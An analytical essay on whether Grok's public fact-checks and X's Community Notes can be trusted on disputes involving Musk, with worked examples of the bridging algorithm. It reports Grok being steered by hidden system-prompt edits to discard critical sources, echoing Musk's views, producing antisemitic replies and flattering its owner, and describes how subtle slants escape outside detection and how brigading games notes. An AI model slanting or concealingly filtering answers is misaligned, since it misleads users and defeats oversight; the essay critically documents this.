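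A tagged reply from Grok stays in the thread, where Ana can challenge it, copy it or put the same question to a competing chatbot. If a private chatbot misleads Ben about Starlink, probably nobody else will see the answer. Public replies have exposed a problem at least once, in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed almost at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

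That was an easy case because the change was so clumsy. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who said that someone would edit the prompt to change a bot's output quickly, without caring about the side effects. The article also describes a more controlled method. In 2024 Anthropic adjusted the inner workings of its chatbot Claude to make it obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic made the obsession obvious on purpose, but a company could presumably use the same method more subtly, which would make the change much harder for readers to notice.

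A subtle slant is very hard to see from single replies. Suppose Grok sides with the critic in 60% of disputes about other carmakers but 50% of comparable disputes about Tesla. Someone using a standard statistical test would need nearly 400 disputes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Ana may see three or four in a year, and each reply could look reasonable.

People also tend to miss bias in AI-generated text. In *Elon Musk's terrifying vision for AI*, Marcus cites a 2024 experiment in which biased autocomplete suggestions changed people's attitudes. Most participants did not notice the bias, and making them aware of it did not remove the effect. Fact-checking is different from autocomplete because Ben knows he is asking for a verdict and may be more on guard.

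Defenders can reply that Ana doesn't have to do the statistics herself. Indicator launched a tracker of "Grok, is this true" requests in March 2026, and researchers have collected Grok's public replies in bulk. The journalists Charlie Warzel and Matteo Wong warn in a passage on the blog ayjay (2025) that any major chatbot "could be subtly tweaked" to favour a viewpoint, but nobody outside OpenAI can collect private ChatGPT conversations in the same way. Grok's public role is a real advantage here, as long as X lets researchers gather the replies and leaves the embarrassing ones up.

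### Whether a slanted chatbot would lose users

Williams argues that Musk loses little by posting falsehoods on X, because his admirers don't mind, but that people would stop using a chatbot as unreliable. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams as saying that reputational and legal risks also push companies toward accuracy. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that developers build mainly for business customers, such as lawyers and bankers, who need accurate answers.

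Musk has also staked his company's reputation on accuracy. He once proposed an AI called "TruthGPT", and the prompts xAI published in 2025 called truth-seeking a "core belief", according to Greenhalgh in *on Grok, other LLMs, and epistemology*. Greenhalgh suspects that Musk wants people to unite around the truth as he and Grok understand it. A company with bad intentions would claim the same aim, so these statements are weak evidence of xAI's intentions. But critics can quote them as a standard when Grok falls short, and they make getting caught more embarrassing for the company.

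The need to keep business customers gives SpaceXAI little reason to keep the public @grok account impartial. A law firm that pays for Grok to summarise contracts would not notice if the account were too kind to Tesla. SpaceXAI writes separate prompts for the account and its chat assistant, so it could slant one without changing the other. Musk also holds enough votes in SpaceX to accept lower profits in exchange for influence, if he wanted to.

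Competition could reward bias if users choose the chatbot they expect to agree with them. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. But Grok labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats', and Republicans kept asking it for fact-checks. That suggests they either value accuracy or didn't know about the pattern.

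Roper doubts that competition among a few large companies would help much. He thinks AI owners have replaced media owners as gatekeepers and have even less interest in challenging the powerful.

### What the defence predicts

If the defenders are right, Grok should treat claims about Tesla or Starlink as it treats similar claims about their competitors. It should also agree with Perplexity about as often on questions involving Musk as on other political questions. If the two bots diverged only on subjects involving Musk, that would count heavily against the convergence argument, even if they agreed almost everywhere else.

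If the exposure argument is right, outsiders will catch interventions within days and the company will reverse them. A slant that researchers discovered only after a year would be evidence against it. If market pressure restrains the company, users should ask Grok less often after a scandal, or move to a competitor. And if Grok is helping people agree on facts again, Republicans and Democrats who read the same reply should disagree less afterward.

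Grok's overall accuracy can't show whether it favours Musk. If 2% of fact-checking requests involved his interests and Grok answered half of those wrongly in his favour, its accuracy across all requests would fall by at most one percentage point, which is too small a drop for most studies to detect reliably.

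## The case for leaving disputes to Community Notes

Supporters of Community Notes want users to settle disputes among themselves, so that nobody has to trust Musk or his chatbot. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, recalled wanting notes on polarising subjects such as Covid to be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree". Individual raters don't have to be impartial, because a note needs support from both sides before X displays it.

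This answers two of the objections to Grok. If someone wrote a note on Ana's post about Starlink, volunteers would judge it, including some who admire Musk and some who can't stand him. They would also follow a rule that anyone can read. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, adds that people who distrust institutions may accept a correction from a crowd that they would reject from a professional fact-checker. She has studied election rumours over several election cycles and has rated notes since 2022.

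### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Suppose Ana is wrong, and Starlink has raised its price only once this year. A contributor can propose a note correcting her, with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it. Twitter's first system accepted a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful, which left it open to manipulation by organised groups. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, described the bridging algorithm that replaced this system. Birdwatch was the original name of Community Notes.

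The algorithm tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of the particular rater.
- iₙ is the helpfulness of the particular note, after allowing for everything else.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both are negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.

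The Community Notes algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without data on party affiliation. It gives similar numbers to people who tend to agree. In practice the numbers closely match raters' politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

X displays the note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and classifies it as not helpful if iₙ is −0.08 or below. If iₙ is in between, the note needs more ratings.

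Many different sets of numbers would predict the ratings about equally well. To choose among them, the algorithm minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on the size of each number. The penalty is 0.15 times the squares of μ, iᵤ and iₙ, but only 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoints. Because the penalty is weighted five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, the algorithm attributes approval to shared politics wherever it can, and credits a note mainly for the approval that remains.

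### Two notes with eight helpful votes each

Two contributors propose notes on Ana's post. The plain note gives Starlink's price history and links to it. The insulting note gives the same history and calls Ana an anti-Musk liar. Each note gets ten ratings, eight of them "helpful". To keep the arithmetic short, we set μ to 0.3, treat every rater as equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and place left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1.

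| Note | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 helpful, 1 not | 4 helpful, 1 not | 0.00 | 0.49 | Displayed |
| Insulting | 2 not | 8 helpful | 0.50 | 0.20 | Needs more ratings |

Both sides liked the plain note equally, so its ratings don't depend on viewpoint. Its eight helpful ratings are each 0.7 above μ and its two unhelpful ones are each 0.3 below, so the differences sum to 5.0. Dividing by 10.15 (ten ratings plus the penalty of 0.15) gives 0.49.

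For the insulting note, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.20 and a viewpoint of 0.50. The formula then predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for right-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for left-leaning ones, which is how they voted. The two notes would have tied in a simple count of votes.

The insulting note would score even lower, at 0.12, if the two left-leaning raters had not rated it, even though all eight of its ratings would then be "helpful." When all the ratings come from one side, the algorithm can't separate a note's quality from its partisan appeal, and the penalty leads it to attribute most of the approval to partisanship.

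By the same arithmetic, either side can nearly veto a note. If ten more left-leaning raters marked the plain note unhelpful, its score would fall to 0.23 and X would stop displaying it, even though every word was true. The real algorithm estimates all the numbers together from a vast number of ratings, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

DiResta describes what looks like such a veto in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its vote counts, and presented the changing numbers as evidence of rigging against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Musk was among those who spread the allegations. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed them. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none got enough agreement for X to display it.

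That is a serious problem for anyone who wants Community Notes to replace Grok in disputes involving Musk. His claims about elections and immigration divide raters by party, so notes on them are especially likely to fail, even if the company doesn't interfere. A note about a Tesla's doors should have a better chance, unless raters now see Tesla as political too.

Twitter's own evidence suggests that the algorithm finds notes with wider appeal than a vote count would. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to Twitter users who were not contributors. Democrats found the notes chosen by the algorithm about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the baseline methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. A gap between the parties remained, with nearly 80% of Democrats calling the algorithm's notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

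The algorithm also determines whose ratings count. In the 2022 version, it ran once to produce provisional results, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time. It also dropped people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings before the final run. They keep out careless and malicious raters, but presumably also some people who were right when the majority was wrong. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the model gives every rater equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, so an expert counts for no more than someone who barely read the note.

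### What outsiders can check and what the owner controls

X publishes the notes, the ratings without the raters' names, the history of each note's status and the scoring code, so outsiders can redo the scoring. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2026) did this in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* for notes written up to June 2026. Four of the several versions of the algorithm that X now runs determine the status of about 89% of displayed notes. The recalculated scores for those notes matched the published threshold of 0.40, with a documented allowance for a displayed note to fall to 0.39.

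Outsiders can't check Grok's answers this way because they don't have its training data and can't rerun its training. Checking Community Notes is still difficult. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues relied on high-performance computers, and an outsider has to assume that the ratings X publishes are complete. But only one capable group needs to do the calculation and tell everyone else.

The owner controls almost everything except the individual votes. X sets the threshold, the filters and the conditions for joining. It decides which kinds of notes qualify for display and how prominently they appear, and it could end the programme at any time. When an outage in May 2025 briefly hid every note on X, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level.

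Publishing the code limits this power by making its use easier to notice. If X raised the threshold to 0.60 for notes on Musk's posts, either the change would appear in the code or the displayed notes would stop matching the recalculated scores. Someone would probably notice within weeks, but they could not force X to reverse the change, and X could stop publishing the data.

### Musk's complaint that others were gaming the system

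On 20 February 2025 Musk wrote that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025). Trump had just claimed that only 4% of Ukrainians approved of their president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A note cited a poll that put the figure at 57%, and Musk shared a post attacking the institute behind the poll for taking US aid money. Several other surveys had found approval between 50% and 70%.

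Musk had a personal reason to be annoyed. CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025) counted at least five of his posts that received notes in the eight days to 23 February. Two of those notes were still visible a few days later. In one exchange, a note contradicted his claim that the Biden administration had left two astronauts in space for political reasons. Musk replied that the note was false and that the "legacy media" was not a reliable source. Contributors then added a note to his reply, saying that X was not supposed to choose the notes.

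Three of the five notes disappeared, but this doesn't show that Musk had them removed. Later ratings can push a note below the threshold, as in the example of the plain note, and a post by Musk attracts many raters. Someone could use the public data to check whether that happened here.

He offered no evidence about governments, but people do try to game the system. CJR also reported on Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. A note correcting one of the channel's posts earned enough support for display about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost that status within about a day. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 more such appeals by that channel and one other. Some of these notes may have lost support for other reasons, but the bridging algorithm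 clearly doesn't make such campaigns pointless.

A week after his complaint, Musk had not explained what he meant to fix. The 0.40 threshold from 2022 was still in force in 2026. By then he was giving the notes more reach. In July 2026 he said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

Supporters can fairly point out that Musk has kept a system that publicly corrects him. But the system survives because he allows it to. Kreuder's medical student was in much the same position with her uncle.

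### No note can confirm that a post is true

If Ana is right about Starlink's prices, Community Notes can't help her. Contributors can write a note saying that her post is accurate, but X will not display it, even if raters on both sides call it helpful.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren used the scoring code that X published in August 2026 to explain why Community Notes doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate. Two rules can promote a note to display, and both skip any note whose author classified the post as "not misleading". The rules that reject notes still apply to these notes. X acknowledges this in its guide and says it plans to make confirming notes eligible eventually.

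The restriction is older than Musk's ownership. Twitter stopped giving confirming notes a status in March 2022 because raters often said that the post didn't need a note. X later resumed scoring them but did not let them qualify as helpful. Twitter's explanation looks weak given the 2022 data, in which raters gave that reason in 11% of their negative ratings of confirming notes but 49% of their negative ratings of notes that called a post misleading.

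Wack and Warren also found 2,981 confirming notes on posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. About 61% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50% for notes that called a post misleading. Grok's clear verdicts on the same posts were split almost evenly between true and false, so the restriction rules out an answer that many users need.

Community Notes cannot confirm that a post is accurate. This rule does not consistently favour Musk, because it applies to his own accurate posts as well as to accurate complaints about Tesla. Anyone who wanted to replace Grok with Community Notes would have to change the rule and still accept that notes cover far fewer posts and usually arrive hours later.

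### A few authors write many of the notes

Community Notes also relies on relatively few writers. About 605,000 people rate or write notes in a typical month, but only around 40,000 write any, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. Since 2024, the top 1% of writers have written 36% of all helpful notes, and the top 7.5% have written half.

This matters less than it would at a newspaper, because prolific authors still need approval from raters who disagree with them. They have more influence over which posts get a note, so if few of them care about Starlink's prices, Ana's post may never get one.

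Note writers are also leaving faster than they used to. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Some might be discouraged because only about a tenth of notes reach the public, and others may have turned to Grok instead.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether having a note displayed makes people more likely to write another. They compared people whose first note scored just above the display threshold with people whose first note scored just below it. Those whose note was displayed were about 10 percentage points more likely to write another, but the margin of error ran from a 3-point decrease to a 24-point increase, so it is unclear whether display had any effect.

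### AI systems now write about half of displayed notes

In September 2025, X began letting outsiders run AI systems that propose notes. Indicator found that these systems wrote 11% of helpful notes that December and about 18% in early January 2026. It later found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of helpful notes in the first three weeks of May. Human raters still decide whether X displays a note, whoever wrote it.

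Li and Bakker tested how real raters judge AI-written notes. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI system searched the web and X, drafted notes and submitted them to Community Notes. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

X displayed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes, but this doesn't necessarily mean the human notes were better. X let AI systems write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human note usually came first. Human notes collected almost twice as many ratings on average, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

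Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, on a scale from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. They then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post and reran the bridging algorithm. The AI notes had an average helpfulness of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. The AI notes also crossed the display threshold slightly more often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

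Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups and estimated the AI notes' advantage over human ones at about 0.10 for neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 for right-leaning raters. Sources may be part of the reason, since the AI system often cited Reuters, Wikipedia and the BBC, while human authors cited posts on X far more often than it did. The study is therefore good evidence that AI notes can match human ones with a divided crowd, but weaker evidence that they win over the people who are hardest to convince. It also doesn't establish that the notes were accurate, because it measured approval and raters can approve of a note that is wrong.

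### Grok drafts notes too

The largest AI author of Community Notes belongs to the company, so Indicator was mostly wrong when it wrote in May that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, reported in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. DiResta, who runs a small note-writing bot, found in October that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate the programme.

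The Community Writer uses two models, Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok that the company trained specially for writing notes. Its work on a post like Ana's would go roughly as follows:

1. Users' requests for a note put the post on a list. A reply such as "@grok is this true?" also counts as a signal, so Ben's question to Grok may help to start the process.
2. A prediction model estimates whether the post is likely to end up with a displayed note. On the longest list, it discards about 83% of posts.
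3. The two Grok models research the post and draft notes, or decide that it doesn't need one.
4. Other models, including another customised Grok, reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't like.
5. The Community Writer submits a surviving draft, with a label telling raters that an AI wrote it.
6. Volunteers rate the note, and the bridging algorithm scores it. If the early ratings are bad, the Community Writer deletes the note.

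Grok also drafts Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok writes a draft, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes for Grok to incorporate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful on average, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. Still, X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

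Leaving disputes to Community Notes instead of Grok can therefore still involve Grok. Miller and colleagues argue that users remain in charge because neither the company nor an AI decides which notes appear. The Community Writer must also follow the same quotas and scoring as outside bots, and the company has published its code and prompts.

But raters can't approve a note that nobody has written. In June, only AI systems proposed notes on 42% of the posts that ended up displaying one. If the company trained Grok to treat false praise of Tesla as not needing a note, human authors would catch only some of it, and the bridging algorithm would not detect what they missed.

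Rater feedback could also subtly steer AI writers away from some disputes. The company trains its special version of Grok on what raters have found helpful, and X gives all AI writers larger quotas when raters like their notes. Both practices reward notes that raters with opposing views will accept, which are usually accurate and politely worded. They also reward avoiding subjects on which raters never agree, which often include claims about Musk.

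Outsiders can look for favouritism because X publishes all the notes and the Community Writer's code names the accounts it has used. Someone could take misleading posts about Tesla and about other carmakers, match them for audience and number of requests, and count how often the company's accounts proposed notes on each group. The test would miss posts that the company kept off the lists, but people can still write notes on those.

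## Whether the owner's influence reaches the answers: the record of interventions

The more often xAI interferes with Grok's answers, the more Ana should discount a verdict that clears Tesla. Outsiders caught Grok favouring Musk or echoing his opinions at least six times between February and November 2025. In some of these cases, someone at xAI had told it to. In others, the company seems not to have expected the answers.

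Musk has been open about wanting to change Grok's politics. In December 2023, the researcher David Rozado gave Grok a political test and placed it on the left. Musk replied that xAI would act immediately to move Grok closer to neutral.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources about Musk

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days users were sharing screenshots in which it said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. The company added a line to the system prompt to stop such answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Few people would object to that edit.

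Another line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that users found it by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asking to see its "thought process". The xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not asked anyone for approval, and said that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line after users pointed it out. Grok 3 was about a week old at most, so the line can't have affected it for longer than that.

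The line in the system prompt restricted which sources Grok could use. Grok could still search for news about Musk, but it had to discard any article that made one particular criticism of him. Readers would have seen no sign in the answer that articles had been left out.

Babuschkin argued that the episode had gone well, because the company left its prompts open and users had caught the problem. But The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt also instructed Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text out of ordinary answers.

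Grok's answers also softened around this time. TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reported that in a single day Grok went from a blunt answer to a long one about how hard it was to name the worst offender. Asked about the change, Grok said it had "recalibrated". This is weak evidence of another edit, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next and Nolan still got Grok to say that Musk "amplifies disinformation". Grok's account of its own reasons is even weaker evidence, since Grok has no record of what the engineers did.

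The change that The Decoder found in April is harder to dismiss. Grok 2 and Grok 3 had both stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even when the site rephrased the question. Their answers also treated the meaning of "misinformation" as open to question, much as Musk does. The Decoder thought this consistency suggested a deliberate change. That is plausible, but nobody found an instruction, and the site reported no explanation from the company. Retrieval might have had the same effect, since many articles about Grok's earlier answers were online by then. Of the 2025 cases, this one comes closest to what critics fear, because the new answer sounded mild and reasonable and showed no sign of an edit.

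### May 2025: "white genocide"

In April 2025 Grok told users that no trustworthy source supported Musk's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. For several hours that day Grok raised the subject in answer to unrelated questions. One user asked it to confirm a baseball pitcher's salary and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. When another asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok briefly addressed the question and then moved on to South Africa, according to SpaceDaily.

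xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, but it did not say who had done it. Someone also deleted many of the replies, Platformer noted. If that was the company, it used its control over published answers as well as over the prompt.

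xAI confirmed that someone had ordered Grok to take a particular position on a subject about which Musk has strong opinions. The company would have called the change unauthorised if a rogue employee had made it, but it might well have said the same to protect Musk. Its statement is therefore very weak evidence about who was responsible or whether Musk knew.

Grok soon drew criticism again, for an answer that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. A later answer from Grok attributed this to the same unauthorised change. xAI promised extra checks on prompt edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

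### June and July 2025: Musk complains and the prompt changes

On 17 June 2025, a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok's public reply, which Musk called a "major fail", contradicted what he had posted three days earlier. Within hours of the shooting of two Minnesota politicians, he had written that the far left was "murderously violent", according to Xataka On's *'Major Fail'*.

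Musk's first remedy was to change the training. He said that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", as Atlanta Black Star's *‘Far Too Much Garbage’* (2025) reported. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Grok 4 came out less than three weeks after Musk's request, but it is unclear whether xAI used any of the replies.

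The system prompt was quicker to change. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Within about three days, the prompt instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The May version had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Users soon noticed a difference. In one reply, Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

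In *Musk's Grok spews antisemitic posts after "improvement"*, Keegan connected the new instructions to Musk's complaint in June, but Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. The best evidence that Musk takes part in this work is his own post of 12 July, reproduced by Maginative (2025), in which he wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". He was referring to the problem of stopping Grok from sounding left-wing without making it praise Hitler.

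### The antisemitic replies

At about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July, xAI updated the code behind the @grok account. Over the next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind "anti-white" activism. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched off Grok's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

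xAI said that the update had accidentally revived some old instructions. Its engineers removed instructions one at a time, tested the results, and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct. The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hatred, this made Grok join in. Musk's own explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", fits this account fairly well.

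Outsiders can't repeat the engineers' tests, and there is some reason to think that the three lines were not the only cause. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that on 8 July xAI also removed the newer instruction about politically incorrect claims. That may have been a precaution, or the company may have suspected that the line had contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts, so an instruction can easily have effects that its author didn't want.

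It seems unlikely that anyone at xAI wanted this result, since the US government's purchasing agency cancelled an arrangement to give its employees access to Grok. But the episode raises doubts about the safeguards xAI had promised in May. The new checks didn't stop the update, and the monitoring team, if it existed by then, took most of a day to switch Grok off.

### The greatest threat to Western civilisation

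On 10 July 2025 Musk responded to another answer he disliked, in which Grok had told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk wrote, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning" (Latin Times, 2025). WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that by the next day Grok was instead naming low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite causes.

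This case links the owner to an answer more directly than any other. Musk singled out a reply and promised to change it, and within a day the chatbot gave a new one that matched his view. The question was a matter of opinion, so neither answer was factually wrong. But if he can change an answer on a matter of opinion that quickly, he could presumably change a verdict on Tesla's doors just as quickly.

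It is less clear how the company did it. On 11 July, xAI gave Grok new instructions to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", but neither mentions birth rates. Distrust of the media might have made Grok drop its answer about misinformation, but it doesn't explain why fertility took its place. Someone may have added a more specific instruction that nobody outside xAI has seen, or Grok may have found Musk's posts on the subject when it searched.

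### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 the *New York Times* published the most systematic study of these changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface for programmers, and attached the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Since the questions stayed the same, the reporters could attribute changes in the answers mainly to the prompts. They examined thousands of answers.

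One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it said the data associated the left with more violent incidents. Its answer on gender changed within three days. On 8 July it said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

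FlowingData reported that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left. On 15 July the company brought back the prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Counting the prompt's removal on 8 July, the company had changed direction four times in ten days.

The overall count is weaker evidence of a push to the right than it sounds. Suppose 21 of the 41 answers moved right, the smallest possible majority, and 14 moved left. If each of these 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would still move right about 16% of the time. The real number may have been well above 21, and the count ignores how far each answer moved. The individual answers are more convincing, because they changed in the direction Musk had publicly asked for.

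The reporters also tested a version of Grok without these instructions, which xAI was already selling to businesses. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the slant in the version X users got came mostly from the system prompt rather than from training.

Rerunning an old prompt doesn't necessarily reproduce the answers users saw at the time. The prompt of 16 May was apparently still in force in June, when Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. In the *Times* test, the same prompt produced a refusal. The model, the search results or the surrounding thread may explain the difference. The analysis is good evidence that xAI's edits changed Grok's politics, but weaker evidence of what Grok was telling people on a given day. The *Times* also didn't ask Grok about Musk's companies.

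### July 2025: Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinion

A day after xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and told it to answer in one word. The summary of Grok's reasoning showed the following steps:

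1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, but that the topic was controversial and a search might help.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
4. It remarked that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer".
5. It answered "Israel".

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard ran a similar test and found that 54 of the 64 citations were about Musk. TechCrunch saw the same behaviour with questions about abortion and immigration, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025). Grok's answer on immigration had a section about its alignment with the views of xAI's founder. Grok did not check Musk's views on harmless subjects, such as the best type of mango.

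Willison looked for an instruction that would explain this. He got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

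Grok's response to a small change of wording supports his guess. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", so that the question was no longer about Grok's own view, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements about the conflict and answered "Palestine".

The company confirmed most of this within days. On 13 July it added a note to the prompt saying that relying on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that it was working on a fix to the model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On 15 July it published the explanation described earlier and told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis". If the new instruction worked, the behaviour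 lasted at most six days. It is unclear when, or whether, xAI finished fixing the model.

Ben's question about Starlink is probably less exposed to this problem, because he asked whether a claim was true, not for Grok's opinion. AFP found that Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions and didn't in most cases. But fact and opinion can be hard to separate. When someone asked whom Grok supported for mayor of New York, it looked at the polls and Musk's posts, and found that his latest posts didn't mention the election. Its answer still warned that one candidate's plans for the minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

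### August 2025: a suspension and a quarrel with a rival

In August 2025 X briefly suspended the Grok account. When it came back, Grok told users that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it. He was right about that, since a chatbot has no special access to its owner's decisions. But X didn't publish a record of who had suspended the account or why, so readers had only an unreliable explanation from Grok and one from Musk, who had an interest in the matter.

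That month Grok also sided with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a public argument with Musk. According to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says Grok's Response Was a 'Major Problem'* (2025), Musk called Grok's statement false and defamatory and said, "This is a major problem". He added that X had at least shown its integrity by leaving the answer up, which is a reasonable point in his favour, since he could have had it deleted. VCPost also wrote that engineers were reportedly reviewing how Grok used outside sources. Nobody seems to have established whether they changed anything, or whether Grok later became less willing to take a rival's side.

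### November 2025: praise for Musk

In November 2025 Grok began claiming that its owner, Musk, was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The praise had started a couple of days before the article, and xAI was apparently already deleting the posts.

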